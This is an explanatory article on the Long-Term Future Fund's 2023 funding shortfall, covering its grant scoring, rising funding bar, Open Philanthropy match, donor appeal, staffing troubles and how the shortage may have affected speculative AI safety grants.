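# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 funding shortfall and its effect on speculative grants

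## The Long-Term Future Fund and what counts as a speculative grant

The Long-Term Future Fund collected donations from the public and from larger funders and made small grants, mostly to individuals working to reduce risks from advanced AI. It opened in 2017, and its managers closed it in 2026. EA Funds, the organisation that ran it, counted more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. Linchuan Zhang (2023) wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that it aimed to improve the long-term course of civilisation by paying for work on global catastrophic risks, above all those from AI and pandemics. Zhang was one of the fund managers, who evaluated applications, usually part-time.

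The Fund grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. In February 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, offered donors four funds, for global health, animal welfare, movement-building and the "long-run future" (*Introducing the EA Funds*, 2017). Nick Beckstead ran the last two alone. All the first managers worked at either the charity evaluator GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in this field. The Centre thought this was an advantage because, at worst, a donation would add to what Open Philanthropy already spent in the area. Beckstead's first grant from the long-run future fund went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that gives practical support to researchers (*EA Newsletter*, 2017).

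By April 2019, a group of managers chose the grants in rounds, through a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). In 2020 they received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021 and also worked at Open Philanthropy, then pushed to replace the three rounds a year with a form that anyone could fill in at any time. The fund told donors that it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million, between March 2022 and March 2023. The average grant hardly changed (roughly $38,000 in 2020 and $35,000 later), so the growth came from funding more people and projects. The share of successful applications also rose, from 16% to 30%.

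The Fund's managers recalled in *Closing the LTFF* that few others made grants for AI safety when it started. It remained a place where someone with an early-stage idea could apply through an open form without an introduction. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund also funded such work in 2023, but they were not simple substitutes. In the discussion that Zhang opened, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only about 10% of the Fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes.

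The managers had reasons for keeping grants small. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020), answering donors' questions, argued that employers avoid unproven people because firing them is painful, even though some would be excellent. A grant for a few months of independent work gives such a person something to show the next employer. One manager added that the team lacked the staff to check each year whether a growing organisation deserved a million dollars. The Fund was still short of staff in 2023, when it was making about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of roughly one and a half full-time employees.

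### How managers scored an application

Each application went first to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The Fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded a set threshold, the funding bar. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, a sister fund from the same team, also uses this procedure, and its *Our grantmaking process* describes the remaining steps. The principal investigator writes an assessment, which the other managers can read before they score. After approval, separate reviewers check matters outside the managers' expertise, such as charity law, and almost every approved application passes.

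Suppose the principal investigator gives a project 4 and two colleagues give it 2 and 1. The average is 2.33, which clears a bar of 2.0 but misses one of 2.5. The Fund used both bars at different times, and a higher one in the summer of 2023. By then, only one manager looked closely at most applications, with the chair as a second reviewer, so the average was often effectively one person's judgement.

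The scores are rough. The Long-Term Future Fund explained that managers mostly tried to estimate how likely an application was to reach the bar, not its expected cost-effectiveness. Once an application was clearly above or below the bar, they stopped refining its score. A project that scored 4 is therefore not necessarily better than one that scored 3.5, while the difference between 2.4 and 2.6 reflects more thought. This matters less for studying scarcity, because a modest change in the budget affects only the applications near the bar, where the scores are most careful.

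Explicit calculation played a small part in the fund's decisions. In comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one manager guessed that the team did back-of-the-envelope estimates for 5% to 20% of grants. Another described comparing applications with an imagined "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If the breakeven grant costs $20,000 and an applicant wants $80,000, the manager asks whether the applicant's project is better than four breakeven grants. This method accounts for cost, but it still depends a good deal on how the manager imagines an uncertain project turning out.

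### Uncertainty, delay and legibility

EA Funds summed up the Fund's niche as "early-stage, small, and speculative projects". In arguments about philanthropy, "speculative" and "risky" can refer to any of three properties of a grant:

- **Uncertainty of result:** how widely the possible outcomes differ when the funder makes the decision. A speculative grant, strictly speaking, is very uncertain in this sense, with a small chance of a large benefit.
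- **Time until payoff:** how long the main benefit takes to arrive. For a long-horizon grant the wait is many years.
- **Legibility:** how easily someone outside the field can tell whether the work is any good.

People confuse the three because they often occur together, but they can also occur separately. In February 2022 the Fund gave $200,000 to three engineers for four months' work on Manifold Markets, a forecasting site where people bet play money. Nobody could be sure it would work, yet within months there was a product that anyone could try. Even so, by June 2023 Zhang, who had evaluated the grant, had grown "more confused" about its total value.

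An early grant to improve the reproducibility of scientific research had a long and doubtful path to reducing catastrophic risk. But the reasoning behind it was public and easy to follow, and almost everyone who discussed it with one of the fund managers considered it among the Fund's least risky grants. In that case, people used "risky" to mean something closer to "hard to understand".

Agent foundations, a field that appears repeatedly in the Fund's records, tends to score high on uncertainty and delay and low on legibility. It is theoretical research on what goals, beliefs and decisions are in an idealised agent, meant to inform AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. One problem it studies is embedded agency. Textbook decision theory usually places the agent outside the world it reasons about, as a chess player sits outside the board. A real AI system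 is part of its world and much smaller than it, so it cannot hold a complete model of its surroundings, and it must also reason about its own workings. Researchers want a theory of rational choice that holds for such a system. If they find one, others must still turn it into methods for building or checking actual systems.

In early 2023 the Fund gave Matt MacDermott $24,000 for three months of agent foundations research and Tamsin Leake $30,000 for six months of work on formal alignment and agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme in the same tradition, received $100,000 to cover half of a two-year stipend. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Kosoy's application, had engaged little with the central work and had found nobody who could explain it straightforwardly. Habryka relied on positive references and on the understanding Kosoy had shown in online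 discussions. Habryka's best guess was that the work might expose mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence, and that correcting them would help other researchers choose between approaches.

By comparison, one grant was for testing existing systems. Alan Chan received $12,321 for a four-month research visit to work with David Krueger on evaluating "non-myopia" in language models, including models trained on human feedback. A non-myopic system takes into account the later consequences of its output as well as the immediate result, which matters if it might steer people or events over time. The tests could measure the wrong thing, but they produce results within months and another researcher can repeat them.

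The Fund also made many upskilling grants, stipends for people to learn the skills AI safety work requires. It paid $5,300 to an anonymous PhD-level mathematician for three months of study in machine learning. The mathematician planned to replicate a published paper on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The replication produces a result within weeks, but the money is wasted if the person never does useful safety work afterwards. When a commenter asked how many recipients were doing such work several years later, a manager at the Fund replied that people often moved into it quickly, but that the Fund had little long-term data.

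| Grant | Uncertainty of result | Time until payoff | Legibility to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory stipend (Kosoy, $100,000) | High | Probably many years | Low, even for a fund manager |
| Model evaluation (Chan, $12,321) | Moderate | Months for the findings | Fairly high, since others can repeat the tests |
| Upskilling (mathematician, $5,300) | High for one person, lower across many | Months for the skills, years for the career | High for the coursework, low for the later career of someone anonymous |

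These placings are matters of judgement, and a different theory project or student would be placed differently. The upskilling row is the hardest to place because the risk depends on how many stipends a funder pays for. A single stipend is risky, but a funder who pays for fifty can expect a fairly steady share to succeed and might reasonably regard the whole group as safe.

### Hits-based giving

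The usual defence of speculative grants is hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures in return for a few very large successes. Open Philanthropy set out the idea in 2016, writing that it would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach*, a 1% chance of $100,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000 both have an expected value of $1,000, so a funder who cares only about expected value would have no preference between them.

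That arithmetic does not favour long shots. The preference for them rests on the empirical claim that the best outcomes in philanthropy are so large that a few of them outweigh everything else. Open Philanthropy supported this claim with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Famous successes are a biased sample, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote, because people rarely write histories of failed projects.

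In 2020, the Fund's managers told donors that they were willing to pay for projects "likely not to work out", though they set a higher bar for renewing a grant than for making it, since by then they could see whether the work was going well. This higher bar is harder on slow work than on risky work, because a failed experiment can be recognized within a year, while a theorist two years into a ten-year problem may have little evidence of success or failure.

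The ARM Fund also argues that speculative grants can have "information value", because funders can learn from them whether a whole type of project is worth supporting. It gives the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI risk. Other funders doubted that such videos were useful, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported Miles partly to find out whether they were. It later renewed its support.

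A funder can tolerate failure without being patient or supporting work that outsiders cannot assess. In 2016 Open Philanthropy embraced all three as separate strengths of philanthropy: the freedom to back projects that fail, to wait decades for an impact and to support work that is "hard to justify to a wide audience". The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, is more guarded in *Hits-Based Giving*. It still defends grants that may take decades to show results, but it wants clear goals and legible outputs from grantees, and declines projects when it is unsure what success would look like. It also warns that estimates for risky projects tend to be too optimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer safer ones. Under those rules Chan's evaluation looks easier to approve than Kosoy's theory, even for a funder willing to take large risks.

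### What it would mean for the shortage to change the mix

A fund with less money makes fewer or smaller grants, so some speculative projects will lose out whatever its managers think about risk. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants in a good year, 30 of them speculative, and 60 grants in total in a lean year. If 18 of the 60 are speculative, the fund has made 12 fewer speculative grants, but their share is still 30%. If only 9 are, their share has halved to 15%, and the shortage may also have shifted the fund away from speculative projects.

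The answer can depend on whether one counts grants or dollars. If the fund made only Kosoy's stipend and nineteen upskilling grants of $5,300 each, theory would make up 5% of the grants but half of the money. Cutting the stipend would then halve spending while removing only one grant.

A change in the mix of grants doesn't prove that the managers' choices changed, because the applicants may have changed too. Comparing success rates is more informative. If a shortage cuts the success rate of safer applications from 30% to 20%, and that of speculative applications from 30% to 10%, then selection has shifted against speculative work, however many people of each kind applied. Long-horizon work needs a separate comparison, because managers could remain as willing to take risks but become less willing to wait for results.

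## How the money ran short and what the Fund asked donors for

Applications to the Fund grew in the two years before its money ran short, from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. With 30% of applications approved and an average grant of about $35,000, that growth would have raised monthly grants from about $370,000 to about $945,000. The Fund actually spent about $1 million a month in March, April and May 2023.

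Some of the new applicants were changing careers. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher with a grant from the Fund, wrote *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023). Two people who replied had recently moved into AI safety after layoffs, one from Amazon and one from Waymo. The former Amazon employee added that the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 had made the work seem more urgent. The Fund also heard from many participants in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, who wanted to continue research they had started there.

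### The loss of income

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. It had funded the FTX Future Fund, which gave large sums that year to projects concerned with the long-term future. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that the Future Fund's low bar for grants had drawn many people into AI safety, who then had to look for support elsewhere. Some never received the grants it had promised them. Others were afraid to spend the money they had received because they might have to return it in the bankruptcy. The collapse therefore reduced the money in the field and sent more people to the remaining funders.

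Holden Karnofsky announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new longtermist commitments (those aimed at the long-term future) while it decided how far to raise its funding bar. It invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund grants, but warned them that it expected the bar to rise. When the pause ended in January 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) listed further reasons to be selective: the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's own spending had both been growing, and Meta's share price had fallen. Much of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

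Individual donors also gave the Fund less. Its managers thought this was largely because other organisations had new gaps to fill after FTX, and they guessed that donors with technology shares or cryptocurrency had less to give. But the Fund was already spending more than it took in during 2022. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (EA Funds, 2023) puts that year's donations to the Fund at $7.4 million and its grants at $12 million. Zhang put the grants at about $10 million, but on either figure the Fund must have drawn on its reserves. By 3 July 2023 these were down to $992,870, about one month's spending.

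A month later the Fund lost its largest regular source of support. Open Philanthropy had provided 40% to 45% of the Fund's money in 2022. On 2 August 2023 Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds and was its only full-time employee, announced that Open Philanthropy would no longer give a fixed amount. The change was meant to make the two organisations more independent. For six months Open Philanthropy would instead give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. It made the same offer to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports the effective altruism movement.

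### How far the bar rose

The managers first raised the Fund's bar for grants, from 2.0 to 2.5, after FTX collapsed. They based the change on Bergal's comparison of the money left for longtermist work across the whole field with the projects that needed it. They estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022, assuming scores meant the same thing throughout.

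The later increases in the bar came from the Fund's own lack of cash. In July 2023, the managers put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared the bar on hold because they were unsure how much money was coming. Bergal expected to make several of them once the fundraising was over. By August the bar had risen to 2.9. In *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) placed the peak at around September 2023 and reported that the bar had since fallen to about its early-2023 level of 2.5.

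To show donors what each funding bar would cost, Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their budgets from the top. The Long-Term Future Fund published the results in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023).

| Period | Bar | Cost of funding everything above it for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | About $7.5 million |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | About $5 million |
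| August 2023 | 2.9 | Between $1 million and $5 million |

These costs are for the applications received in 2023. Earlier, when the bar was 2.0, the Fund never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months because it received fewer good applications. If it had kept that bar, it would have needed to spend more than ever before while its income was falling. Its reserves and firm promises would have covered only about $1 million of grants over the next six months.

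The Fund's policy on saving also made the bar sensitive to donations. The managers smoothed spending over a few months but generally did not save money from one year for the next. If donations were unexpectedly low, they planned to raise the bar or refer applicants to other funders. They did not consider themselves experts on when the field should spend its money, and they could not invest idle donations as boldly as a foundation or a wealthy individual could. Donors had also complained about funds that were slow to pay out. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, tried to make the best grants over decades. The Fund's approach let it make more grants in 2022 but left it with little in reserve in 2023.

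After the managers disclosed that grants were on hold, a commenter said they had just spoken to an applicant who had heard nothing about it. In September, Zhang acknowledged that the Fund was delayed partly because it was waiting for money while trying to interest other funders in the same projects.

During 2021 and 2022 the managers tried to keep their bar for grants roughly level with Open Philanthropy's. Zhang thought that the two bars differed considerably by the summer of 2023, particularly after June, and that the Fund's marginal grants were noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's. If so, the Fund was rejecting some projects that were better than ones Open Philanthropy, its former supporter, was still funding. Zhang expected the bars to be roughly level again by about October if the fundraising went well.

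### Two calculations of the gap

Parikh published the first estimate of the shortfall on 2 August. The Fund could spend $1 million a month on projects above its bar. Based on recent trends, donors would give about $120,000 a month without a special appeal, and Open Philanthropy's two-to-one match would add $240,000. That left $640,000 a month uncovered, or $3.84 million over six months. Because the match would triple each new donation, Parikh divided the shortfall by three and concluded that about $1.27 million in new donations would close it.

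That division is correct only while the match lasts. Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million would run out once donors had given $1.75 million, bringing the Fund's total to $5.25 million. To reach the $6 million it wanted, the Fund would need another $750,000 in unmatched donations, which would bring the donors' share to $2.5 million. Parikh already expected $720,000 of that, so donors would need to give $1.78 million more, about half a million dollars above the published figure.

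The second estimate, in the appeal of 29 August, took the ceiling into account. EA Funds increased the spending target to $6.2 million by adding $200,000 for the Fund's share of running costs, which it had previously raised separately. It also rounded the expected donations down to $700,000. With the match, those would bring in $2.1 million, leaving $4.1 million to raise. The next $1.05 million from donors would attract the remaining $2.1 million of the match, for a total of $3.15 million. Donors would then have to give the final $950,000 without matching, so the Fund needed $2 million in new donations.

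| Six months | 2 August, as published | 2 August, with the ceiling applied | 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending target | $6.0 million | $6.0 million | $6.2 million |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.72 million | $0.72 million | $0.70 million |
| Match on those donations | $1.44 million | $1.44 million | $1.40 million |
| Shortfall | $3.84 million | $3.84 million | $4.10 million |
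| New donations needed | $1.27 million | $1.78 million | $2.00 million |

The Fund's position had barely changed between the two dates. Most of the increase from $1.27 million to $2 million came from the ceiling, and most of the rest came from the running costs.

The Fund's spending target was uncertain. In July the managers hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year, or $5 million for six months. In August they again gave $5 million, this time as the cost of grants at a bar of 2.5, but both calculations of the funding gap used $6 million for what was supposed to be the same bar. With a $5 million target, the match would not run out and about $950,000 in new donations would be enough, less than half of what the Fund requested.

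### What the match was worth to a donor

Under the old arrangement, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give the Fund a dollar less and spend it on something else. With the match, each donation instead led Open Philanthropy to give the Fund more. Open Philanthropy would probably have otherwise spent that money on other longtermist grants, so the value of the match depended on how good those grants were.

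Zhang gave donors two examples. If a donor thinks a dollar does 90% as much good at Open Philanthropy as at the Fund, moving $2 from Open Philanthropy to the Fund gains only 20 cents' worth of good, so a $1 donation is worth $1.20. If the donor thinks a dollar does only 10% as much good at Open Philanthropy, moving the $2 gains $1.80 and the donation is worth $2.80. The 2:1 rate therefore added little value for a donor who trusted both funders about equally.

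Open Philanthropy also would not match some of the donors who could have filled the gap most easily: those who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds together, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Claire Zabel, who supervised this area of its grantmaking, worried that matching them would make the funds more dependent on existing major donors. She also told readers not to take the match as a strong endorsement, although Open Philanthropy's experience with the funds had been good enough for it to make the offer.

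Some donors were suspicious of the offer for that reason. One of them, Michael St. Jules, suggested in the discussion of the appeal that the match resembled an "exit grant", the final grant a funder makes when leaving an area. St. Jules noted that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar so much that about half of its earlier longtermist grants would no longer qualify, and thought the Fund might not qualify either. Parikh saw Open Philanthropy's history of large grants and its offer of a match as some evidence that it valued the Fund's work. Both readings are consistent with a funder that wanted a more independent partner and had less money to give away.

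### The appeal and its result

The August appeal requested about $2.7 million for the Fund over six months, including $2 million in new donations and roughly $700,000 that its managers already expected. Lawrence Chan, a new guest manager, reported wanting to fund a third to a half of a batch of AI safety applications, far more than the Fund could afford. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would go to some of the best opportunities in Habryka's time as a grantmaker, partly because the SERI MATS applications were urgent and unusually good.

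Parikh and Zhang also listed reasons not to give. The Fund had less control over its grantees than a director has over employees, so it might fail to stop someone from doing something harmful. Its short grants might also be encouraging talented people to live from one application to the next when they could do more good in an ordinary job.

A user of LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, had a more basic objection. The user would have given $300,000 to $400,000 immediately but feared that AI safety work was in practice helping to advance AI capabilities. With the match, that donation could have covered more than a fifth of the $4.1 million shortfall. Several managers replied, but Zhang and colleagues later conceded that they could not give strong assurances that the Fund would never support harmful work.

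Donations came in quickly at first. On 13 September, Zhang (posting as Linch, 2023) announced that the Fund had about $1.1 million in donations and highly credible promises, which the match would raise to $3.3 million. The Fund could spend about $550,000 a month, $450,000 less than its target. That would pay for every project it would have chosen with a $1 million budget and about half of those it would have added with $5 million. Zhang judged that the Fund was "no longer very funding constrained" for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more money.

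Giving then slowed. By mid-November donors had given about $1.28 million of the $1.75 million needed to use the whole match, only $180,000 more than two months earlier. Parikh's original forecast implied $240,000 over the same period without any appeal. Some regular donors had probably given early in response to the appeal, as Zhang had suspected in September. But many people make their annual donations in December. On 21 December Zhang announced that the Fund had reached the limit of its match, more than a month before the deadline. The EA Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match.

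Donations and matching funds totaled $5.25 million, or 85% of the $6.2 million target. It is less clear how much of this the appeal added. If donors would otherwise have given $700,000, the appeal brought in about $1 million more in donations and about $2 million more in matching funds from Open Philanthropy. But the $700,000 was extrapolated from a weak period that did not include December. Zhang had estimated that an ordinary end-of-year appeal, launched in November, would raise between $1 million and $2 million before matching. On that estimate, much of the money would have come anyway, and the August appeal mainly brought it forward to a time when the Fund had grants on hold.

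### Short of money or short of grantmakers?

In July 2023 Wentworth wrote that money had suddenly become the limit on AI alignment funding within the past month or two. For years before that, grantmakers had told Wentworth that they had money left over and too few promising people and projects to spend it on. Wentworth acknowledged relying mostly on word of mouth, but named the Fund and Lightspeed Grants, a new funder, as examples. According to Lightspeed figures later posted by a rejected applicant, 600 applicants had requested about $150 million, and Lightspeed had planned to give away $5 million.

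Wentworth expected grantmakers to see much less value in upskilling grants and in programmes for junior people. Recruitment and training are worth funding when money is plentiful and researchers are scarce, but when good researchers are already going without support, training more of them adds to the number who need funding.

The Lightspeed figures do not show how many good projects went without money, because anyone can ask for a large sum. Another commenter estimated that high-quality projects alone had requested $2 million to $3 million, well under the $5 million available. But the model's range was $25,000 to $25 million, so it is weak evidence for either side.

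Others thought the real shortage was of people able to judge applications. Open Philanthropy staff had told one commenter at a conference that they did not have enough qualified grantmakers to give money away quickly. Another commenter noted that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Fund made 135 averaging about $38,000. Since a small grant can take nearly as much work to assess as a large one, a funder with plenty of money but few staff will tend to favour established organisations. The commenter concluded that individuals and small projects were shorter of money than organisations. A third participant replied that Open Philanthropy had acted like a funder limited by money, since it had raised its bar after the FTX collapse and given the smaller amount of money available as the reason.

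When Wentworth reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding Limited Right Now*, a reader called Mckiev challenged the Fund more directly, pointing out that its own statistics page showed $2 million in the bank. Mckiev would have found the case more convincing if the Fund had spent nearly everything and then published a list of, say, 20 more grants it wanted to make. Zhang replied on 10 August that the balance was really $1.8 million and that the Fund had already promised some of it to grantees it had not yet paid. The Fund was also giving out more each month than it received, despite having raised its bar for funding twice since November 2022. Mckiev accepted the explanation.

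Zhang's answer and the grants on hold show that the Fund itself was short of money, but they are not evidence about the field as a whole, where funders faced different limits. In the September discussion with donors, Bergal said that many grantmakers at Open Philanthropy were extremely short of time and that only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. Habryka doubted that Open Philanthropy could take on the Fund's applicants itself, and thought the only practical way for it to support them was to make a large grant to the Fund. But Open Philanthropy had just replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match.

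The argument continued after the Fund lowered its bar. A commenter discussing a later post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, questioned the claim that hiring one fewer grantmaker would leave millions of dollars unspent for another year. The commenter said they could name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million.

The Fund was also short of grantmakers. Bergal recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that three permanent managers had joined and left during Bergal's time there. This shortage limited Habryka's support for the appeal. Habryka was enthusiastic about the next $1.3 million but unsure about the value of more than about $2 million, and publicly favoured "a somewhat modest but not huge amount" of funding. The Fund had too few staff and replied too slowly to make good use of all the money it was requesting.

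The Fund's later spending was closer to Habryka's caution than to the official target. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024) that the managers recommended $6.29 million in grants over those eleven months. This was about $570,000 a month, little more than half of the $1 million a month that both gap calculations assumed. Lack of money explains at least part of the difference, since donors did not complete the match until late December. But with so few people to assess applications, the Fund might have struggled to reach $1 million a month even if the money had arrived in August.

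## Who ran the Fund, from the 2023 change of chair to the 2026 closure

The Fund's management and its finances both changed in 2023. On the day Parikh announced the end of Open Philanthropy's fixed support, Bergal announced that the Fund would need a new chair. Several experienced managers had already left, and those who remained were falling behind with applications. Over the next three years the Fund moved from one legal parent organization to another and then closed. New people and new rules can change what a funder supports even when its income stays the same, so a fall in speculative grants after the summer of 2023 would not be enough to show that the shortage caused it.

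### Why the chair left

Bergal announced the departure on 2 August 2023, in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, and planned to leave in October. Bergal had joined Open Philanthropy two months after becoming chair in 2021. Max Daniel, who also worked there, stepped down as chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund on the day of the announcement. Both reported to Claire Zabel, who regularly advised Parikh and sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that EA Funds was legally part of. Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' operating costs.

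Early in 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff proposed loosening these ties. Parikh, who explained the plan for EA Funds, agreed, hoping that small projects would depend less on a single funder, that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that the Fund could support work Open Philanthropy considered less promising. Some fund managers had been giving Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than either Parikh or the Open Philanthropy employee who evaluated EA Funds thought necessary.

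Zabel wanted other grantmakers to find good projects that Open Philanthropy might miss. But Zabel also wanted to keep its money for the projects it considered best, which helps explain why Open Philanthropy offered a temporary match rather than a lasting commitment. Parikh added that the separation would protect each organisation from the other's mistakes.

On its own, more independence should have made the Fund readier to back unusual work. If the shortage made it less ready, the two effects could have partly cancelled out, so an unchanged mix of grants would not prove that the shortage had no effect. The gain in independence was probably modest, though, because Open Philanthropy had attached few conditions to its money and, as an organisation, knew little about the Fund's day-to-day work. When asked how the separation would bring in different perspectives, Parikh said he expected to make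 some decisions differently from Open Philanthropy but had no plan to seek out disagreement.

### The search for a replacement

Parikh expected the chair to be hard to replace. Few people had grantmaking experience, the best candidates usually had other valuable work, and some worried that a job so closely tied to effective altruism would limit their careers. The Fund had been losing managers for similar reasons. The three permanent managers who joined and left under Bergal were Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger, both AI safety researchers, and Rebecca Kagan.

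Kagan left because of the extra work that came with a seat on the Effective Ventures board after FTX collapsed. Kagan then decided not to return, having become sceptical of part-time managers moving money mostly within their own social circles with little supervision. Kagan thought the Fund had recruited from too narrow a pool, and that people with more time and less expertise could do the job well with more support.

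Zhang considered expertise the most important qualification for a chair. In September 2023, Zhang argued that a funder of a new science must understand the work quickly and broadly, though they need not be one of its best researchers. Otherwise, Zhang warned, mediocre scientists or non-technical people end up setting the research agenda without meaning to. Zhang preferred a chair who knew AI alignment to one who knew biosecurity or nuclear risk, because the Fund made more grants in alignment than in any other technical field.

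Zhang, Parikh and Bergal advertised the job on 5 October 2023 in *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*. They offered between $120,000 and $240,000 a year, starting with a three-month trial, and gave three or more years of research as an example of the technical background they wanted. They admitted to "significant strategic confusion". The managers disagreed about how far to concentrate on AI, whether to oppose the big AI companies more directly, and whether independent research and upskilling were better uses of money than established organisations. A strong chair who settled those questions would have changed the mix of grants whatever the Fund's income. The new chair was also supposed to resist pressure towards short-term goals, so the job as advertised favoured long-horizon work.

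The three planned to interview about 30 candidates and pay them for trial tasks. They extended the deadline to mid-November and finished assessing a first batch a few days later. The search does not seem to have produced a full-time chair. In December 2025 a reader asked whether the Fund had given up on hiring one, and in April 2026 EA Funds was again looking for full-time leadership.

Parikh took on the role alongside other jobs. According to Harri's *Brief updates on EAIF*, Parikh was already running EA Funds and serving as interim chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund by September 2023, and still chaired that fund in 2024. In 2026 Lightcone Commons, a new platform for distributing donations, listed Parikh as head of the Long-Term Future Fund and managing director of the ARM Fund. Although the separation from Open Philanthropy had removed one overlap of roles, several funds now depended on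 Parikh.

Zhang had meanwhile become a nearly full-time contractor for EA Funds and planned to stay until it was more stable or its managers decided to wind it down. Guest managers helped with the backlog. One of them, Lawrence Chan, had recently moved from technical alignment research to AI governance and was keen to fund work that might slow AI development and leave more time for safety research. Parikh was unsure whether such work would help or do harm.

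Daniel Eth, another manager, thought the Fund had historically made too many biosecurity grants and given AI too little priority. Parikh replied that most of those grants were made before the FTX crash, when the Fund had enough money to make them reasonable. Eth accepted this but still tended to score biosecurity applications lower than his colleagues did. A fall in biosecurity grants after 2023 could therefore have come from a higher bar due to the shortage, or from Eth and like-minded managers casting a larger share of the votes.

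### How many people judged each application

Under the old system of three rounds a year, about five managers discussed roughly 50 applications at a time. By 2023 they were handling more than that every month, usually in three to ten hours a week each. Bergal described this as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The chair had once been an ordinary manager who also assigned applications, but Bergal was also tracking deadlines and checking most decisions. Every departure added to the chair's work because new managers needed the most help.

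The managers gave different figures for how many people judged an application. Bergal and Habryka both said it was usually one manager plus the chair. In the September 2023 discussion with donors, Zhang said that about two or three people typically rated an application.

These accounts are compatible if Zhang counted everyone who scored an application and Bergal counted only those who investigated it, since one investigator and the chair make two raters. Eth added that more managers tended to vote when an application was close to the bar, unusually large, or likely to do serious harm if it went wrong. Managers could score from the investigator's notes, so a third manager could vote without investigating the application.

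The extra votes on marginal grants reduced the influence of any one manager's taste. They did less to protect an odd project that its first reader scored far below the bar, because few others would then look at it closely. Someone who could follow a difficult theory, or who trusted the right references, might have scored the same project much higher. If the only manager sympathetic to an area left, grants in that area could decline without anyone deciding to cut them. Habryka said the managers had recently discussed so few grants that disagreements rarely had a chance to surface.

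The managers wanted more discussion. In the chair advertisement, they imagined a weekly meeting with 40 minutes set aside for potentially controversial grants.

### Slow replies

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median wait for a response was 29 days. The mean over the Fund's whole history was 54 days, although Bergal warned that this figure was unstable. A few very long waits had raised it well above the median. EA Funds said on its website that applicants would hear back within eight weeks, and typically within four, so the median was close to the typical wait it advertised and the mean was close to the maximum.

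In the September discussion that Zhang opened, the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey called the problem severe. Carey understood that applicants might have to send several emails and wait weeks beyond the Fund's own deadline to learn what was happening. Carey suggested that if the Fund could not manage the basics, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should perhaps look elsewhere.

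Zhang thought this was fair and admitted to often feeling the same way as a manager. Parikh disagreed. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the Fund had evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended about $13 million in grants, mostly with part-time staff, and Parikh had heard similar complaints about other funders. A commenter with long experience in charity fundraising guessed that 80% of foundations took longer than two months.

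Carey's main complaint still holds despite that comparison. The Fund had set the eight-week limit itself, and someone deciding whether to turn down a job needs an accurate decision date more than a short average wait. Habryka blamed a roughly fivefold rise in the number of grants, most of it recent, and expected the service to recover once the field had adjusted to FTX's collapse. Another commenter replied that the growth had lasted between eight months and two years, long enough for the Fund to adapt. Bergal thought the Fund should return to fixed rounds if it could not hire full-time staff within a few months.

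Applicants complained too. One wrote in a comment on Parikh's August announcement that their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of their decision to shut down AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter AI safety. The applicant did not say publicly what had gone wrong.

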